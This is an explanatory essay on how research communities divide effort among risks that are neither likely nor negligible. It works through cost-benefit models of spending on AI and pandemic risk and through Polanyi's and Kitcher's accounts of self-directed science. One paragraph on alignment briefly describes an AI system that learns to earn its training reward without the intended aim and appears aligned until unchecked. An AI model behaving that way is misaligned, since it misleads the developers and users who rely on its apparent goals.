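# How research communities allocate effort to risks that are neither likely nor negligible

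## What a mid-range risk is and how research effort is measured

Research communities have limited money, people and time to divide among many possible harms. Some harms are close to certain. Heart disease will kill people next year, and health agencies know roughly how many. Other harms are so improbable that hardly anyone works on them. Some serious harms fall in between. They will probably not happen in the period anyone is planning for, but the chance is too large to dismiss. People in public health and disaster planning have long asked how much research such harms should get. The question is newer in artificial intelligence, where some researchers fear that systems more capable than people will not do what their makers intend.

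A mid-range risk is a serious harm with a probability of roughly one in a thousand to one in five over the relevant period. "Risk" here means the "potential for adverse consequences", which depends on both the size of the consequences and the uncertainty around them. Nathaniel Cooke uses this definition, taken from the UN's climate panel, in an introduction to disaster research.

The two limits are a convention. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that probability has "no natural threshold between 'high' and 'low'", and governments draw lines to suit their planning. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts sudden emergencies into five bands of likelihood: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. It puts a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% within five years, which is mostly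 inside the mid-range. An earlier British method, in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally included only risks with at least a one in 100,000 chance of occurring over the coming year.

### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

A probability means little until someone states the period. Suppose a harm has the same chance p of happening in every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year unharmed is 1 - p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one occurrence in n years is therefore

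1 - (1 - p)^n

Suppose a hypothetical accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it never happens in 50 years is 0.999^50, or about 0.951, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 4.9%. Multiplying 0.1% by 50 gives 5%, which is slightly too high because it counts histories with two accidents twice. The table gives the same conversion for other periods and for risks ten times smaller and larger.

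| Yearly chance | 5 years | 50 years | 100 years | 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% | 92% |

A harm with a yearly chance of 0.01% is below the mid-range over five years and inside it over fifty. One with a yearly chance of 1% is inside the range over five years and above it over fifty. The invented accident is in the mid-range over periods of one to about 223 years, although the accident itself is the same throughout.

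Official ratings also depend on the time window. The British register uses a five-year window for accidents and natural hazards but a two-year window for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. A yearly chance of 0.1% would therefore put an accident in the second-lowest likelihood band and an attack, at just under 0.2%, in the lowest. If the five-year pandemic estimate of 5–25% held steady for twenty years, the chance over the whole period would be between 19% and 68%, and a pandemic would count as likely across most of that range.

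The formula fails when the yearly chance changes. To handle this, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) splits the years to 2100 into a baseline period and a later "time of perils" in which engineered pandemics are more likely. For each period, it raises the yearly chance that the event does not happen to the power of the number of years, then multiplies the two results. This method is better for any risk that depends on a developing technology, though it also requires guessing when the chance will change.

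It makes sense to assess a risk over the period in which the decision at hand has consequences. That period is the life of the dam for a dam builder, and the time in which findings could still be used for a research funder. People who disagree about whether a risk is worth studying sometimes agree about the yearly chance and differ only on which period to consider.

### Why the middle is awkward

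Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the invented accident would kill two million people, its expected loss is 0.1% of two million, or 2,000 deaths a year. A disease that reliably kills 2,000 people every year has the same expected loss. But the disease produces death certificates, patients and doctors who treat it, while the accident has a 95% chance of not happening in a given fifty-year period, and so of producing none of these.

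Likely harms happen often enough to leave records that researchers can use to estimate their probability. With ten or more years of records, hydrologists can estimate how often a river reaches a given height, and more years improve the estimate, according to *Floods* by the US Geological Survey (USGS). Rarity makes estimation harder, even for floods. According to the encyclopedia article *100-year flood*, such a flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, whatever happened the year before, and the gaps between these floods on the Danube at Passau from 1501 to 2013 ranged from 37 to 192 years.

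With a mid-range risk there may be no events to count. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing has happened in E years of observation, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is -ln(0.05)/E, or about 3/E. Ten years without an event rule out only rates above roughly 0.3 a year, and lowering the bound to 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 such years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies the rule to space settlements, using a 99% chance of surviving a century as an example of a design target. By the same arithmetic, proving from experience alone that settlements meet this target would take around 30,000 settlement-years without a catastrophe. The paper instead proposes testing the parts by causing faults on purpose, measuring repair times, and feeding the results into a model of the whole. That is reasonable, but it takes research effort. A likely harm produces much of its data without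 such effort, but for a mid-range risk somebody has to decide to collect the data before knowing whether it will be worth collecting.

For very small probabilities, it is disputed whether to multiply probability by value at all. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and he dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory favours giving up any sure good for a minute chance of a vast one. A timid theory sometimes favours passing up any gain, however large, to avoid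 a slight drop in probability. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Dividing time has the same effect. If fifty years are split into months, the invented accident has less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in any given month.

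Physicists have had a version of this argument about particle colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), put the chance that an accelerator destroys the Earth below one in a trillion a year and called it "reassuringly small". *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputed a step in the derivation and added that accepting even one in a trillion would be far out of line with radiation policy. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* had earlier derived a limit of about one in a quadrillion a year from that policy, counting only people now alive. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-trillion chance comes to 0.008 expected deaths a year. Whether that number is negligible or unacceptable depends on whether one thinks expected deaths are the right measure for such improbable events.

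This dispute mostly doesn't apply to mid-range risks. People wear seatbelts to guard against dangers with probabilities far smaller than one in a thousand, and Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that dismisses mainstream work on long-term risks without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But a risk may have a 5% probability while the chance that any single grant prevents the harm is one in a million, so a funder who distrusts tiny probabilities can still doubt the grant.

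### What the next unit of work buys

Expected loss measures how bad a problem is. A funder also needs to know the marginal return, which is how much the next unit of money or work would reduce harm. Suppose the first $10 million of research on the invented accident would cut its fifty-year probability from 4.9% to 4.4%, and the next $10 million would cut it from 4.4% to 4.2%. At two million deaths per accident, the first $10 million would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and the next $10 million only 4,000, even though the expected loss after the first grant would still be 88,000 deaths.

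Returns usually fall because researchers solve the easier problems early. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that in a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total resources tends to produce the same benefit. Returns are then logarithmic, and a field that has absorbed 1,000 units of work gets about a fifth as much from the next unit as it did at 200. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest. Several fields that study mid-range risks are young, so the warning applies to them.

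Some research helps only by improving a later decision. The value of information is how much better a decision becomes, on average, if someone reduces an uncertainty before making it. For example, a government might be able to spend $100 million on a measure that would prevent a $2 billion harm. Experts think there is a 40% chance that the harm's probability is 10% and a 60% chance that it is zero. The overall probability is therefore 4% and the expected loss is $80 million, so the measure is not worth buying. If a study could settle which probability is correct, the government would buy the measure only if the answer were 10%. Its expected cost would fall from $80 million to $40 million (40% of $100 million), so the study is worth up to $40 million. If the measure cost $5 billion, no finding would lead the government to buy it, and the study would be worth nothing.

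### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Nearly everyone wants research on a risk to be proportionate, but people disagree about what that means. On one reading, effort should be proportional to expected loss. In health research this is called the "fair-share principle", which Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, traces to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. It holds that, tractability aside, a disease that causes 10% of all suffering from disease should get 10% of the research budget. On the other reading, effort is proportionate when marginal returns are equal, so that moving a dollar from one problem to another would gain nothing.

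Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, shows how the readings come apart. His model has two equally severe diseases with N1 and N2 sufferers. Spending X on a disease finds a cure with probability X^a, where a lies between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. A funder who wants to cure as many people as possible should spend until the last dollar does equal good on both diseases, which gives

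X1/X2 = (N1/N2)^(1/(1 - a))

If a is one half and the first disease is twice as common as the second, it should get four times as much money, or 80% of the budget. Under the fair-share rule, it would get 67%.

The choice of rule hardly matters in that example, since the 80–20 split yields only about 1% more expected cures. Differences in tractability matter far more. Lichtenberg extends the model by giving each disease its own research productivity, which multiplies the number of sufferers in the formula. If research on the common disease is a tenth as productive as research on the rare one, the common disease's best share drops to about 4%, and a funder who stays at 67% forgoes more than a quarter of the achievable cures. The same reasoning applies to mid-range risks, with expected loss replacing the number of sufferers.

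The two readings agree in one special case, where returns are logarithmic and each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of either loss. Equalising marginal returns then means spending in proportion to loss.

A funder can do well under one definition of a risk's fair share and badly under the other. Lichtenberg judged the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which administer most federal health research, "pretty close" to the best allocation in his framework. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, compared NIH funding with five measures of burden across 27 conditions. They found almost no linear relationship, with burden accounting for less than 3% of the variation in funding. The studies used different data and periods, so the difference in definitions cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the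 claim that a risk gets less than its share is incomplete without a definition of that share.

### Counting research effort

Research effort is what a field spends on a question, and people count it in papers, people, money or computing power.

Money is the most common measure of research effort, but it is less exact than it looks. Lichtenberg quotes the NIH's warning that an institute's budget is an inadequate guide to spending on any one disease, because several institutes may study the same disease and much basic research belongs to no particular disease. Looking at a single funder can also mislead. *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research* found that a British public programme spent proportionately little on cancer and heart disease, as one would expect where large charities already pay for that work.

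Paper counts are easy to collect and cover many countries, but they give a short comment the same weight as a ten-year trial and leave out research that companies don't publish. They also depend on how someone labels the work, as do counts from grant databases. The database Lichtenberg used held 63,289 grants for 1995. Specialists had tagged each grant with around fifteen terms from a list of about nine thousand, so one project could count towards several diseases.

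A headcount can measure effort in a young field better than funding does, because such a field often lacks trained people rather than money. But it doesn't measure their skill, their equipment or how much of the week they spend on the question. Computing power is most useful as a measure in AI, where experiments on large models need many expensive chips. It misses theoretical work, which needs few chips, and it is hard to divide between two purposes when one experiment serves both.

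None of the four measures shows how much harm was avoided. The British study cites an analysis of fifty years of NIH funding in which higher funding was associated with a falling burden of heart disease and stroke, but had no clear association with the burden of cancer or diabetes.

### Alignment and the cases to set beside it

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. This is difficult because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well on a test or please a human judge, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A system can learn to earn the reward without acquiring the aim behind it, and may appear to have that aim until it faces a new situation or does work that its judges cannot check. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, capability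 research aims to make them more able, and some work does both. Many expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe fall in the mid-range, though how reliable they are is a separate question. The British register treats AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk and assesses it by another method instead of placing it in the register's bands.

Three older fields have faced a similar allocation problem. Astronomers have a funded programme to search for asteroids that might strike the Earth, although such strikes are rare. Climate scientists must decide how much to study tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the central estimate. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and the dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, where the research may itself create the danger. Cooke summarises Karin Kuhlemann's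 argument that scholars of catastrophe favour sudden, tidy threats such as asteroids and hostile AI over slow, messy ones such as climate change.

Some people favor allocating research funding in proportion to expected harm. Others would let researchers choose their own problems, arguing that researchers know best where progress is possible. A third group would restrict hazardous work before deciding how to divide the budget. A government could combine these approaches, for instance by banning a few experiments and letting scientists choose freely among the rest.

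Any of these views needs a mechanism to put it into practice. A mandate legally requires an agency to reach a stated research goal by a stated date. A reserved share is a fixed fraction of money or computing power that can be used only for safety research. A trigger threshold is a level of probability or capability, agreed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Outside review is an assessment of a risk by people who neither do nor fund the work that creates it.

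## The case for effort in proportion to expected harm

People who want effort to follow expected harm usually base their argument on a method that governments already use. A transport agency deciding whether to require a safety feature estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, multiplies that number by a standard monetary value per death prevented, and compares the total with the cost. Applied to engineered pandemics or an AI catastrophe, the same method seems to justify far more spending than governments now make. Most of the literature making this argument is about prevention in general, from vaccines to arms control, and treats research as one item in the budget.

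In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the possible deaths of billions of people now alive justify much more prevention, even if future people do not count at all. They deliberately avoid the better-known argument that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. They object that many people reject this premise, and that a government acting on it would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

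The approach has precedents. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) names the American judge Richard Posner, writing in 2004, as one of the first to argue that cost-benefit analysis can handle extinction risks even when its inputs are partly speculation. Posner, and Jason Matheny in 2007, made rough estimates for asteroid impacts and high-energy physics experiments. Matheny concluded that halving this century's chance of an extinction-level impact would be worth far more than it cost. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny for counting the lives of future generations and then holding the result to thresholds meant for ordinary public programmes, a practice they reject.

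### The price of a 1% risk of death

Economists call the dollar value used in these calculations the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from how much people pay for smoke alarms, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. It measures what a small reduction in the chance of dying is worth to people, not the price of any particular person's survival. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about this size.

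Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the $10 million figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. At that figure, a typical American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than average GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year, but it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the risk might materialise, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. This is the value of removing the risk completely and doesn't account for whether spending can do so.

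The $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. People cannot keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows, because their income is limited. Jones partly allows for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

Covid had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice over AI is therefore not outlandish, since many experts think the risk is at least as large. He admits that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper by Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people.

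### From willingness to pay to a budget

Jones then builds a model to bring in the effectiveness of spending. A typical citizen divides income between consumption and protection over a period of about ten years, at the end of which a single catastrophe either happens or does not. The citizen should keep adding to protection until the last dollar is worth as much in extra survival as it would have been in consumption. This gives the condition

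s/(1 - s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on protection, δ is the chance of catastrophe that remains, and v is the value of the citizen's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Annual consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a person, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, and the best share is about 1.8%.

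For a full solution Jones has to say how the risk falls as spending rises. The assumption amounts to

remaining risk = r(1 - f) + rf(1 - e)^(sT)

where r is the risk with no spending, f is the fraction that money could ever remove, T is the number of years, and e is the fraction of the removable part that one entire year's GDP would remove. In the baseline r is 1%, f and e are both one half, and T is ten years. So half a percentage point of risk will remain whatever anyone does, and every year's worth of GDP halves the rest. Jones also lowers v to about 120, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. The table shows the best level of spending in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

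| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk at most | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk at most | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
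| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Doubling the risk raises spending by only about half, because returns diminish. Jones is therefore equalising marginal returns, which is what "proportionate" usually means in this literature. Spending is lower when measures are weak, because they are not worth buying in bulk, and also when they are powerful, because less money is enough. A longer horizon lowers the yearly share because spending is spread over more years.

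The best amount to spend can also be zero, if even the first dollar does too little good. This happens when the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or when spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

Jones does not know the true values, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, letting the risk vary from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was at least 1% in 86.5% of runs. These results are the basis for the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios.

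### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% figure fails an ordinary cost-benefit test on Jones's own numbers. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years of income, or about $88,000 a person even at the $56,000 a year he uses to convert the value of life. The spending lowers the chance of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In his opening argument, he valued removing the entire risk at 5–10% of income a year, so removing a third of it cannot be worth 15.8%.

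The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of a ten-year period but values life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times more valuable relative to its cost. If both use the same unit and the period is ten years, each result applies to a risk ten times larger. The best share of GDP to spend is then 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. With the other baseline values unchanged, it is zero for any risk below about 2.4%, so most runs of the main simulation, where the risk averaged 1%, would also give zero.

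This check applies to the March 2025 working paper. Jones kept the conclusion about 1% of GDP in the published chapter's abstract.

The case for large spending can still hold after the correction, but it now depends on a high estimate of either the risk or how well spending reduces it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Accepting those numbers for the coming decade still gives a budget of 8–16% of GDP. If the risk is 1%, a large budget is justified only if spending works much better than the baseline assumes. By the corrected formula, spending a year's GDP would have to remove more than about 80% of the removable risk.

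### A package for $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley think the first few hundred billion dollars would work much better. They use a list of measures for the US government rather than a smooth curve. The measures are prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear danger, and research on AI safety and governance. The costs add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of the money is for biological defences, and up to $10 billion is for AI.

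The estimate of the danger relies mainly on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined chance is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade if the risk is constant. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least five billion people out of a population of under nine billion, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

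They assume that the whole package would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by the five-ninths of people who would die and by 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost.

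About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

These assumptions are much more optimistic than Jones's about what a dollar achieves. The package costs about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, that much money would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect at least 0.1 percentage points, about twenty times as much. Both estimates could be right, because a list of neglected measures should reduce risk more per dollar than the average across spending of several per cent of GDP. The case for spending the first few hundred billion dollars is therefore much stronger than the case for spending trillions.

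### The risk a planner would accept

Another way to value safety is to ask how much risk a large benefit would justify. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to build AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. The AI would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but there is some chance that it would have the wrong goals and humanity would die out at once. In their baseline, the planner builds the AI only if that chance is below 0.28%.

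The number is low because, in the model's baseline, well-being at any moment rises with consumption but can never exceed 2. Someone who consumes a hundred times the subsistence minimum is already at 1.8, so even explosive growth can add only a little well-being, while extinction removes all of it.

How fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks depends on a single parameter, called relative risk aversion. The baseline sets it at 1.5. At 1, well-being has no ceiling, and the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to 45%. At 2, it drops to about 0.001%. Growth matters much less. At the baseline risk aversion, cutting the growth rate from 30% to 5% only lowers the tolerable risk to 0.11%. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion and add that economists know little about how to apply the parameter to humanity as a whole. It is probably safest to conclude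 from the model that a small chance of extinction can outweigh a huge economic gain, and to put little weight on the 0.28% figure.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety if AI were going to be built anyway. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety research. But the 87.5% figure assumes that the sacrifice would certainly remove the risk, which nobody can promise. Their model, unlike Jones's, has no term for the effectiveness of spending, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety could be worth and doesn't show whether another research grant would be worth its cost.

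Some writers think risks of this kind should never be traded against money. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) compares the practice to a cost-benefit analysis of Russian roulette, where a player who loses can never play again. This is a fair objection to analyses that treat ruin like any other loss, but Growiec and Prettner count the loss of everything that would have followed and still find a small risk worth taking. A rule against all trade-offs also doesn't help a government divide a limited budget between two risks of ruin.

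### Dividing a budget among several risks

Suppose a government must split a fixed budget among several threats to human survival. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so if the risks are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) shows that this leads to some surprising choices. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%, even though the increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

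In general, an improvement of a given size matters more when the survival probability is lower to begin with. Raising that probability from 4% to 9% for one risk more than doubles the overall chance of survival, while raising it from 40% to 80% only doubles it. Money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability, which is how much a given sum would raise that probability.

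Elga and his co-authors tested whether people see this. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. For each risk, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the entire budget on that risk would reduce that chance. The researchers prepared 120 such problems and gave each person six. Across two experiments, 2,072 people finished and passed an attention check.

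Participants rightly gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, but they gave too little to the risks with the poorest odds of survival and spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (all the money on one risk) to about 1.10 (three equal shares), their answers averaged 1.03, while the best answers averaged 0.83. In the second experiment, the researchers described the same problems in terms of survival and told one group how many times the full budget would multiply each survival probability, but neither change helped. In the group given these factors, 59% of people failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

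Multiplying the chances of survival hardly matters for mid-range risks. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that if every risk is below 10%, one can simply add up the reductions. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, the improvement is worth 24% more. A mid-range risk is never above one in five, so the effect stays below about 25%, which is small compared with the likely errors in any estimate of effectiveness.

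The tendency to spread money evenly is more relevant to real budgets, because it could lead a funder to give similar grants to problems with very different prospects. It is hard to tell from the experiment how much harm this would do, because the participants were laypeople rather than officials and the design assumed that the last dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the first. If returns diminish, some spreading is sensible. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall chance of catastrophe, so that they don't have to compare projects one by one.

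### What money can buy

The case for large spending is weakest on how effective the spending would be, which these papers assume and do not measure. Jones assumes as a baseline that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk from AI, but no experiment supports one half over one tenth. Shulman and Thornley's defence of their 0.1 percentage points depends on their judgement about a thought experiment. They imagine a vast set of worlds that match the evidence about ours and consider it "plausible" that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand.

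The case is stronger for pandemics than for AI, because history provides some evidence about pandemics and no comparable record for AI. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

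On their most cautious values, the $10 billion in their package for AI safety and governance over a decade pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone who doubts that anybody can estimate so small an effect may still oppose the spending, but it would be odd to be confident that $10 billion would achieve less.

Larger sums would be hard to spend well at short notice. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, enough to employ 560,000 researchers at $500,000 each. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. Nobody could hire and train 560,000 good researchers in a year or two, and a rush of money might mostly raise salaries or lead people to relabel existing projects. Jones's formula does not account for this, because it treats a dollar as equally effective in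 any year and at any pace of spending.

Supporters can reply that there are ways to reduce the risk besides research. In the Covid comparison, people gave up economic activity to be safer, and the equivalent for AI might be slower deployment, which reduces output but needs few new specialists. Supporters can also reply that if specialists take a long time to train, that is a reason to start early. Both replies seem right, but they support a budget that grows over time, or a mixture of research and restraint. Neither shows that research alone could use 1% of GDP.

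The probability is the other weak point. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that nobody has to believe in a 90% chance of disaster, because "even if the probability is 1%", people accept economically large measures. Yet in the corrected version of the model, raising the risk from 2% to 5% raises the best level of spending from nothing to 8.3% of GDP. Reasonable people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than that, and whether anyone can measure such probabilities well enough is a separate question.

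Shulman and Thornley reply that exact estimates are often unnecessary because the risk only has to exceed some low value. That argument works for a cheap package, but not for spending on the scale that Jones discusses, where the answer depends on whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Averaging over many simulations does not solve the problem either, because the average of the best budgets for a million possible worlds is not, in general, the best budget for someone who does not know which world they are in.

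A funder who is unsure how much safety work reduces risk can first pay to find out. If spending a year's GDP on safety work might remove either a fifth or four-fifths of the avoidable risk from AI, a programme costing a few billion dollars could be worth more for what it reveals about the work's effectiveness than for any risk it removes directly. The funder would need to measure the programme's results and start it early enough for the findings to affect the larger budget.

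## The case for letting researchers choose their own problems

A funder who pays for a pilot programme to learn what safety work achieves must first choose the programme, and some philosophers and scientists think funders should not make that choice. The strongest form of their view is that nobody should steer research by estimated danger. One argument for it is that researchers who want recognition already spread themselves well over the available problems, and know things about those problems that no planner could collect. Another is that estimates of speculative harms are too unreliable to justify taking money from work on harms that people can count. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

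### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) asks the reader to imagine a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If an organiser divides the pieces equally and each helper works alone, few of the pieces each helper holds will fit together. The helpers do much better working in sight of one another, because each piece that goes in shows the others what to try next. If a central authority directed them, the whole group could achieve only what one person could. Polanyi thought that scientists cooperate in the same way by watching each other's published results, as if guided by an "invisible hand".

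A planner also cannot foresee which work will matter. When Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme in January 1945 about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, neither could think of any, forty years after its publication. The atomic bomb followed within months. Einstein could not have planned for it, since a dozen or more major discoveries had to come first. Polanyi concluded that you can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

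Polanyi had also seen an attempt to steer research fail. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities worried that the universities were filling posts according to fashion, and it asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations, which had almost no effect. One called for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi. This is weak evidence against steering in general, because the universities were free to ignore the recommendations.

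The jigsaw analogy also assumes that the helpers want to finish the whole puzzle and that no piece matters more than another, but a society facing a serious risk may need one particular part by a certain date. Polanyi says scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject. These standards don't include the harm that a finding might prevent. Polanyi allowed that scientists may turn to public tasks in an emergency. He also set aside research done in industrial and government laboratories, which leaves out much of the work on AI because companies do it.

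### A hundred chemists and one prize

Polanyi's helpers might still all work on the same part of the puzzle. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains why they might not, with an example in which chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which is more likely to work, or they can guess and build models. If every chemist therefore chooses crystallography, nobody builds models, and the community fails if crystallography doesn't work for this molecule.

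Suppose there are 100 chemists. With unlimited staff, crystallography would have a 60% chance of success and model building a 20% chance, and at most one of them can work. In the simpler version of Kitcher's model, a method with n chemists succeeds with probability

p(1 - e^(-kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k is how quickly its chance rises as people join. If k is 0.1, the first ten chemists on a method bring its chance to 63% of p and the first thirty bring it to 95%, so putting all 100 on crystallography would add little. The number who should use crystallography is (kN + ln p1 - ln p2)/2k, or about 55, where N is the total number of chemists and p1 and p2 are the values of p for crystallography and the other method.

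Now suppose the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. While all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches alone to model building has a 1.9% chance, because nobody else is using that method. Others follow until switching no longer improves a chemist's chance, which leaves 77 on crystallography and 23 building models.

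| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Each tries to win the prize | 77 | 23 | 78.0% |
| A planner with perfect knowledge assigns them | 55 | 45 | 79.5% |

The prize seekers come within two percentage points of the best possible result without anyone directing them. Kitcher shows that when a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join it, prize seekers divide roughly in proportion to each method's prospects, which here would be 75 to 25.

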